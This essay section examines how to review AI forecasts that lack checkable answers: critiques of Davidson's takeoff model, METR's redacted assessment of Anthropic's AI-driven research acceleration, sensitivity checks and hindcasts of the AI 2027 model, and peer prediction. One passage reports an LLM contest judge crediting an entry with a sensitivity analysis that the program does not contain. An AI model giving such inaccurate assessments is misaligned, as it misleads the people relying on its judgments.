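Another highly graded objection was that the model multiplies hardware by software, so a better algorithm brings the same advantage at any scale. The reviewer cited measurements in which the advantage of a newer type of neural network over an older one grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.18. Between the largest training runs of the time, about 10²⁴ operations, and the 10³⁶ that the reviewer used for human-level AI, this advantage would grow by a factor of (10¹²)^0.18, or about 150. Three such advances would together give a factor of several million. The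 arithmetic is right, but the estimate extrapolates from one comparison between two designs across twelve orders of magnitude.

The remaining high-graded objection was that Davidson's default settings did not allow developers to make up for less training by giving a system more computing time when it is used. The reviewer thought developers would certainly make this trade and that it changed the results a great deal. Developers have since done so routinely, with models that reason at length before answering.

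The reviewer gave lack of validation a medium grade. They suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years, but conceded that Davidson had probably chosen some inputs to fit that decade. They also suggested listing surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The reviewer was not enthusiastic about either idea, and accepted that a model like this can be useful even if nobody can validate it.

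The reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would be much faster and sooner than Davidson's model predicted, because a new technique might bring AI to human level within the decade, and the model could not represent such a jump. If no such jump came and something like the model did apply, they expected a slower takeoff than Davidson did, because the compute gap was probably larger. The reviewer never proposed a corrected number of years, and a single score or revised estimate would have hidden that these two possibilities would shift the estimate in opposite directions.

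Another critic sent Davidson a review with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged them to publish it. One argument concerned the penalty for many researchers working at once. Davidson set this to 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^0.7, or about 1.6, times as fast. At 0.1 it would be only 1.07 times as fast, which adds about five years under Davidson's best-guess settings. One critic thought the model understated progress in software, while the other thought it overstated how much extra researchers would help. Davidson could correct a mistake in combining lower bounds, but had no similar way to settle which critic was right.

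### Paid evaluation in public

The Unjournal is a nonprofit that pays researchers to evaluate papers and publishes the results. Its *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2* (2024) review the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chances of global catastrophes. Both evaluations are anonymous and came out within a few days of each other.

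Evaluators for The Unjournal write comments and also rate a paper from 0 to 100 on several criteria, relative to other recent work in the field, with a 90% interval for each rating. They also say how good a journal the paper deserves and predict how good a journal will publish it. The Unjournal can score that prediction once the paper is published, even when nobody can check the paper's conclusions. The tournament paper appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

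Two important issues in the evaluation were whether the tournament's questions were well framed and whether its experts were reasonably chosen. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds rather than percentages. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the skilled forecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the forecasters, so the experts who finished were probably not typical of their fields.

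The Unjournal later asked Claude to compare the working paper with the published version. The comparison, *Deep Analysis*, concluded that the evaluators' comments may have prompted some changes, but that the published paper did not adopt several major suggestions, including more statistical inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might have been wrong. An evaluation also has less influence when it arrives a year after a paper's release than when it arrives before. Davidson had a working version of the takeoff model by December 2021 and spent about a year adding features, responding to feedback and testing it before publication.

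### How far reviewers agree

If two experts would score the same estimate very differently, the result of a review depends heavily on which experts the funder asks. Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, tested this on 25 real cancer research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They recruited 43 reviewers and copied the NIH's procedure, in which two to four reviewers scored each proposal and listed its strengths and weaknesses. On average, two scores for the same proposal were no closer together than two scores for different proposals. Reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of weaknesses deserved, so one reviewer's "high severity" may be another's "medium".

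The 25 proposals were all good, since the NIH had eventually funded every one of them. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) found that reviewers in their data agreed to some extent across the full range of proposals, but measured agreement fell to about zero when only the best proposals were included. Pier and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to whether reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, but it is a reason for caution when reviewers rank the finalists in a contest.

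The machine learning conference NeurIPS has tested its reviewing twice by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on more than a third. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Among the accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not predict later citations.

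The second experiment, in 2021, had similar results, although the conference was more than five times as large. Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee.

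More recently, in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how often two human reviewers of the same paper raised the same points. The overlap was about 29% for journals in the *Nature* family and 35% for the machine learning conference ICLR. The 2026 study of research ideas discussed in the previous section found more agreement on scores, with a correlation of 0.57 between experts.

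Low overlap between reviewers is a problem for a funder who wants a score, but it helps one who wants to find mistakes, because a second reviewer will usually notice things the first one missed. The objections to Davidson's model are also easier to use than a score, since Davidson or any other reader can examine each one separately.

### Reviewers who see private evidence

The reviewers of Davidson's model and the tournament paper worked from documents that other people could read, but METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic relied on evidence that outsiders can't see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks,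 training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Accounting for the choice of which models to include and other choices of method widens the range to 1.1 to 2.9.

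METR combined this measurement with its private evidence to reach its overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought that factors besides AI had probably mattered in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

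The interviews and internal data also helped METR decide how much weight to give other evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about 2 times faster.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's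 Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold decision

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had already told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy, and five days after METR's report it declared the threshold met, based on expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day before the declaration, Anthropic had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

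A company that bases its decision on expected progress can act before the acceleration has fully arrived. But the decision is harder to check, because outsiders would need to see the company's forecast and the reasons for it. People will be able to tell from Anthropic's future models how fast it progressed, but not how much of that progress came from AI.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can examine METR's reasoning about the public evidence. For example, METR gets a lower figure of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Other researchers can test both explanations against published results.

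They can't do the same for most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table describing in general terms what it had seen but could not discuss, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

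Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but said the redactions protected commercially sensitive details. The competitive risk may be real, but outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary. They can at least check whether the reviewer was willing to comment on the redactions. In November, METR stated that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

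Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies should publish more of the evidence instead of relying on evaluators' private judgment. Cotra thinks the science of measuring AI risks is too young for evaluators to audit a company against settled standards. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, publishing it lets more of them interpret it.

If a company can't publish the evidence, it could give a second team the same access and ask it to write its conclusions before seeing the first team's. Two estimates of 2 would be more convincing than one, while estimates of 1.3 and 3 would show how much the estimate depended on the choice of reviewers. Agreement would not prove that the teams were right, especially if they shared assumptions.

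### Choosing reviewers, avoiding conflicts and paying for the work

An estimator who chooses the reviewers can choose sympathetic ones without meaning to. Davidson thanks 27 people for feedback in the full *Takeoff speeds report*. Some, such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had publicly disagreed about takeoff for years, and others were academic economists. Several were Davidson's colleagues at Open Philanthropy. One colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had produced the estimates of human-level AI's training needs that the model uses. The reviewer who filled in the form said they did not really trust estimates of that kind. A colleague may know the model better, but an outsider has less reason to hold back such an objection.

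METR's independence is disputed. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

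Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

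These measures limit the influence of money better than the influence of access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it criticised them anyway and disagreed with Anthropic's account of its July models. In May 2026, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. This record is evidence against the claim that METR simply defers to Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides how much METR can see and publish.

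Cost limits how often anyone can use reviews like these. METR's assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks. The Unjournal pays a few hundred dollars for an evaluation, which is affordable for a paper that took months to write but about as much as QURI's entire $300 prize. The organiser of a contest that size could afford one expert for an hour or two. That would be enough time to run niplav's program and question its growth rate after 2012, but probably not to find a better figure.

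## What can robustness checks show without an answer?

An expert with an hour to spend on niplav's program probably can't find better inputs for it, but can change the existing ones and see how much the total changes. This kind of robustness check doesn't need a true answer because it compares the model with altered versions of itself. The analyst can vary one input, vary all of them together, or change the model's structure. Another check, hindcasting, uses events that are already known. The analyst runs the model from a past date and compares its results with what happened next.

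### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much its answer changes. In the simplest form, the analyst sets one input to the bottom of its range and then to the top, keeping the others at their middle values. niplav's program has four main inputs. With these at their middle values, the years from 2012 to 2025 contribute about 755,000 of the program's 865,000 researcher-years. The table shows how the 2012–2025 figure changes.

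| Input | Range in the program | Researcher-years since 2012, lowest to highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in ordinary years | 8% to 15% | 190,000 to 3.0 million | 16 |
| Growth after 2012 | 15% to 40% | 304,000 to 2.1 million | 7 |
| Growth in AI winters | −5% to +10% | 313,000 to 1.8 million | 6 |
| Researchers in 1956 | 40 to 60 | 617,000 to 925,000 | 1.5 |

The growth rate in ordinary years matters most, even though all of those years come before 2012, because it determines how large the field was when the boom began. The program applies this rate for 44 years, over which the difference between 8% and 15% compounds to a factor of 16.

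It is also the input with the least evidence. Historians know roughly who attended the Dartmouth conference, but that number hardly affects the result. The program gives no source for any of its growth rates, and its only comment on the ordinary rate is that the early period had "slow but steady growth". It uses the same rate for 1980 to 1987 and for 1993 to 2012, which the comment doesn't cover.

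A real headcount for a recent year would remove most of this influence. The program contains none, and gets its figure of 166,000 researchers in 2025 by growing the 1956 figure for 69 years. If somebody counted the people doing AI research in 2025 and also got 166,000, an analyst could work backwards from that number, and the ordinary growth rate would no longer affect the years since 2012. Growth after 2012 would still matter, but less. The total since 2012 would be about 1.1 million at 15% growth and 575,000 at 40%, a factor of two. Faster growth would now lower the total instead of raising it, because if the 2025 figure is fixed, faster growth means that fewer people were working in the earlier years.

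At the middle growth rate, the total since 2012 is about 4.6 times the 2025 headcount, so an error in the headcount, or a different definition of an AI researcher, changes the total by the same percentage.

A reviewer of Davidson's takeoff model warned that checks that change one input can mislead, because they hold every other input at its default value. In niplav's program, for example, raising growth after 2012 from 15% to 40% adds about 1.8 million researcher-years if ordinary growth has its middle value, but 7 million if ordinary growth is 15% and only 440,000 if it is 8%. The same caution applies to the five-year delay that one critic calculated by changing a single input of Davidson's model.

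In one of its robustness runs, the LLM judge in QURI's contest credited niplav's entry with "sensitivity analysis through varying growth rates". The program uses ranges for the growth rates but never shows which of them matters.

### Changing all the inputs together

Squiggle produced niplav's 90% interval by repeatedly drawing a value for each input from its range, so it already varied all the inputs at once. This captures combinations that one-at-a-time checks miss, such as fast growth in every period.

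An analyst can also calculate how much of the spread comes from each input. On a logarithmic scale, ordinary growth accounts for slightly more than half of the variance in the total since 2012. Growth after 2012 accounts for a quarter, growth in the winters for about a fifth, and the number of researchers in 1956 for less than 1%. A reviewer with time to research only one input should therefore look for evidence about ordinary growth, or for a headcount that makes estimating it unnecessary.

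The interval also depends on an assumption that the program doesn't vary. In each run, the program draws one growth rate and uses it for all the ordinary years, so a run that draws 15% has 44 years of 15% growth. If each of the three ordinary stretches and each of the two winters instead had its own rate, drawn from the same ranges, fast growth in one stretch would often offset slow growth in another. For the total since 2012, the top of the 90% interval would then be about 17 times the bottom, compared with about 45 times under niplav's assumption.

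A single rate makes more sense if niplav was unsure how fast a young science typically grows, because a mistake about that would affect every decade, whereas separate rates make more sense if niplav was unsure how much the decades differed from one another.

### Changing the structure: the AI 2027 forecast

These checks still take the model's form for granted, and a dispute over a well-known AI forecast shows how much can depend on that form. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems overtake the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent later that year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The forecasters' own median dates were later than 2027, but they published a model to show that 2027 was plausible.

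The simpler version of the model starts from METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system completes with a given success rate, here 80%. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They asked when the horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this would require a horizon of ten years. A co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, thought 1.5 months would be enough.

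If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, that is 73 months. But the forecasters put 40% to 45% weight on a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months, which is 37 months for 16.3 doublings. Choosing this curve over the constant rate shortens the forecast by three years, before the model adds any speed-up from AI helping with research.

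In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique. One objection was that the doublings on the accelerating curve take at most 45 months in total, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite by then regardless of its starting value or the level a superhuman coder needs. Somebody on Reddit had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder was then 2035, but the single most likely date was still mid-2026.

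The forecasters replied that an analyst shouldn't change the starting horizon on its own. They think the horizon's doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This illustrates the takeoff reviewer's point about default values. However, the model's code let people change the starting horizon alone without warning them.

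titotal's broader objection was that the data could not show which curve was right. METR's data then had only 11 points. titotal fitted two different curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the fits were almost equally good. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, without endorsing any of them. They reached Lifland's ten-year threshold in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031, 2035 and never. The forecasters liked this exercise and said it would have been at home on their own blog. The two steepest curves now look wrong, since in August 2026 the group's median forecasts for fully automated coding were still more than a year away.

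The case for the accelerating curve therefore rests mainly on an argument about what a time horizon measures. The forecasters measure a task by how long it takes people. An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, and if a finite amount of computing power is enough to build such a system, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. Others take the horizon to measure a task's inherent difficulty, such as its number of steps. On that view there will always be harder tasks, so the horizon need never become infinite. titotal also doubted that an infinite horizon makes sense, since it would describe a task that takes a person forever. Sensitivity analysis can show how much the forecast depends on the definition, but it can't settle which definition is right.

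The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. They rejected most of titotal's criticisms, and later said they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. Even so, correcting the problems the two critics found, and a few the forecasters found themselves, moved Lifland's median for this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

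### How far the forecasts moved in a year

The group had a new model by the end of 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. The group traced the five-year version of this gap to four changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated, and diminishing returns to software research | 2 years |
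| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. Two of the five years came from changes in how the model treats AI's help with research, and part of that change corrected an assumption the forecasters hadn't noticed. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, even as good ideas became harder to find. Varying the old model's inputs over any range would not have revealed this assumption.

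Kokotajlo also tried the new model with a purely exponential horizon, which pushed its date for full automation of coding back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the date was 2030. Changing either the shape of the curve or the years used to estimate the doubling time moved the date by about as much as the whole revision did.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, then moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters now estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed for full automation from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. That threshold is a judgment about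 future technology and could not have come from METR's data.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI's help. In a simple version of this method, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level corresponding to full automation. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

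This model is simple enough to test by hand. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested after an adjustment, the date becomes November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range that METR measured in its experiment with programmers, the date becomes May 2029. Kokotajlo, like METR, thinks the experiment's figures are too low.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automation of coding, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same forecaster had guessed the inputs for each method and all three methods fed into the same larger model. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the choice of inputs might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had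 already seen the results of the simplified uplift model.

### Running a model on the past

Hindcasting gives an analyst something outside the model to compare it with. titotal tried it on the AI 2027 model, which assumes that AI's help multiplies the speed of research by a growing factor, where 1 means no help. The factor was 1.1 in early 2025. Run backwards to 2022, the model gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down, so something had to be wrong. The result also implied that research had sped up by about two thirds since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3% and 30%.

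The cause was a bug in the code. The forecasters had meant to let the factor's excess over 1 grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5 on Lifland's figures, but the code made the whole factor grow exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through, the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, while the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. Anyone looking only at the forecast could easily have missed the mistake, because a factor of 3 in a future year seems no stranger than a factor of 1.9. The forecasters had not tried a hindcast before publishing, and said they would have caught the bug if they had.

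After the fix, the accelerating curve fitted METR's past measurements much better and the exponential curve fitted them worse. The forecasters admitted this was largely luck. They also gave little weight to the earliest measurements, which come from a different set of tasks. METR's method gives GPT-3, a language model from 2020, an 80% horizon of two seconds, which is hard to interpret.

A hindcast can also separate errors in a model's inputs from errors in its form. Davidson's takeoff model originally put human-level AI at about 2040. AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and that the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the error in the original date therefore came from the inputs, but the earlier date doesn't show that the model's form is right.

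Authors usually know the past when they build their models, so a good fit to past data may only show that they adjusted the model until it fitted. The takeoff reviewer worried about this when Davidson's model was started in 2012. A forecast written down in advance avoids the problem. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

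Even this check depended on how the predictions were averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category figures, which made their scenario look less accurate. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027.

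In November, Naam (2026) reached a much harsher verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can handle in real work. The scenario's task lengths were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's, a gap of nearly seven doublings. Part of the gap comes from measuring different kinds of work, since METR's tasks come with clear instructions and real research often doesn't. But the scenario describes AI taking over real research, so Naam's comparison is arguably closer to the scenario's claim.

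A past headcount would provide a check on niplav's program, which gives about 390 AI researchers in 1980 and 7,500 in 2012. If a historian found that 2,000 people worked on AI in 1980, either the program's starting number for 1956 or its early growth rate would have to be too low. A match would be weaker evidence, because a starting number that is too low and a growth rate that is too high could cancel out.

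### The result that every version missed

In August 2026 the group's model also implied a forecast of how much AI would be speeding up progress by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, later calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given that result a probability of less than 4%.

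METR's figure is also an estimate that can't be checked against an answer, so it can't prove the model wrong. The group still found it convincing enough to change its forecasts. All the authors now expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best researchers working without AI.

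To update the model, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The date became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that implies a less abrupt rise. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it makes the new forecast depend on the most extreme simulations, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely in August. If the model missed the speed-up because of a flaw in its structure, the remaining simulations have that flaw too. In November, Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, including wrong inputs and wrong structure, but could not reach strong conclusions.

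The earlier sensitivity checks varied the inputs and used three methods to set the date. They measured how far the forecasts disagreed with one another, so they could not have given advance warning. Every version gave a low probability to what METR reported, so their agreement reflected shared assumptions.

### Would a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

Some structural assumptions matter mainly for what happens after AI can do research on its own. One concerns whether that research would hit a compute bottleneck. AI systems that improve AI could set off a feedback loop, but experiments need computing power, and millions of automated researchers might have to wait for a limited number of chips.

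One simple way to describe the loop is by how long each doubling of AI's contribution takes compared with the one before. In the AI 2027 takeoff model, the ratio was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months, and all later doublings together add only about three more. In the group's December 2025 model, the ratio is 1.2 in the median case if the only thing improving is AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Each doubling is then slower than the last, and five take 45 months if the first again takes six. Takeoff in the full model would be faster, because it also allows for growth in computing power.

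The uncertainty around that 1.2 is large. In 38% of the simulations the ratio is below 1, so the doublings speed up, and in 17% it is at least as favourable to a fast takeoff as in the AI 2027 model. A judge who saw only the median would conclude that the loop fades out and miss the model's 38% chance that it doesn't.

Davidson and Houlden have also simulated takeoff, for the research organisation Forethought. They started from trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, and expressed AI's gains as the equivalent of more researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a better basis, and its model also lets the supply of computing power grow. The two models are built to answer almost the same question, so comparing them tests their structural assumptions, which changing the inputs of either one cannot do.

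The METR report added some evidence about whether a shortage of computing power will hold back AI progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic without computing power running short. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which some economists hold, but not a later shortage, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs, which automated researchers can't do without more chips. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

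### Several analysts, one set of data

Analysts make different choices, so giving several of them the same data shows how much a result depends on who did the analysis. The six analyses of COVID-19's origin that FLF described are an extreme case. Analysts did this less formally with METR's report in the weeks after it came out.

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of short posts. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. That jump came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models had a similar jump only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time boost from a new training method, and that Anthropic had it later. Nobody credited AI coding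 assistants with OpenAI's jump, because the assistants weren't good enough in 2024.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should stay at its new, faster pace. If AI is driving the change, the pace should keep rising. Future models will therefore provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable doing so over the following weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but that computing power for experiments is also a likely driver. Tadepalli also questions the AI Futures Model's assumption that going from superhuman AI research to expert-level work in every field is just another research milestone. AI may need data from those other fields that research inside an AI company can't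 produce. METR's report has no evidence on this, so it gives readers who already doubted the assumption no reason to change their minds.

These analysts chose their own questions, so nobody can calculate the spread of answers to a single question from their work, though it does show which assumption to test next. To measure that spread, an organiser could give several teams niplav's question and the same three hours, and ask each to write down a total before seeing the others'.

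### Checks that authors choose

The person who builds a model usually decides which checks to report. The more complicated version of the AI 2027 model included a forecast of when AI would reach 1.5 on a set of machine learning tasks, a score the forecasters took as the level of the best human. They fitted a curve that levels off at a maximum of 2.0, and wrote that changing this maximum didn't change the forecast much. They had tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, all above the target. titotal pointed out that with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The forecasters replied that they had meant only the range they tested, and clarified the text.

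The curve had little effect on the forecast because the forecasters used the fit only to inform their judgment and entered dates by hand. They also published a graph of rising time horizons that readers could easily mistake for the model's output, but it came from a simplified calculation with its own bug. Readers who compared the graph with new AI models were therefore testing that calculation instead of the model. An outsider found both problems by reading the code, which was public.

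ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the recent pace. Outsiders cannot run some checks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger programmers had done the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Kokotajlo had raised the same issue a year earlier and guessed that it made little difference.

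Estimators can also make a model look robust by narrowing its ranges. If niplav had set ordinary growth at 11% to 12% instead of 8% to 15%, changing that input would have moved the total since 2012 by a factor of 1.5 instead of 16, even with no new evidence for the narrower range. A judge should therefore choose the ranges for a check, and ask what supports them, before looking at the entrant's. Rerunning a program like niplav's with different numbers takes only a few minutes because the code is public.

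## How can people be paid for honesty by comparing their reports?

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it needs an answer to score them against. Peer prediction instead pays people according to how their reports relate to one another. If two forecasters study a question separately and both learn something true about it, their findings will tend to agree, and an organiser can use that tendency to reward honesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the original scheme for ratings of products, restaurants and academic papers, but it can also be used for forecasts that nobody can check.

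### A forecast of what someone else will report

Suppose an organiser asks whether AI takeoff will be fast or slow, and everyone agrees beforehand that the two are equally likely. Each forecaster then researches the question on her own, and her research points to the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer that is.

Suppose a forecaster's research points to "fast", and she now thinks a fast takeoff is 70% likely. A randomly chosen peer's research has a 70% chance of also pointing to "fast" if the takeoff will be fast, and a 30% chance if it won't. The overall chance that the peer found "fast" is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If her research had pointed to "slow", it would be 0.42.

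She only has to report "fast" or "slow", and the organiser turns her report into a prediction about the peer's. The predicted chance that the peer reports "fast" is 58% if she reports "fast" and 42% if she reports "slow". The organiser then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule, treating the peer's report as the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the peer's actual report. If the peer is honest, a truthful "fast" earns her an average of 0.58 × ln 0.58 + 0.42 × ln 0.42 = −0.680, and a false "slow" earns an average of −0.732. The organiser can add a fixed sum to make every payment positive without changing which report is best.

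This scheme works like a bonus for agreeing when both answers are equally likely at the start, but the two differ when one answer is more likely. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she will hide her complaint if she is paid for agreeing.

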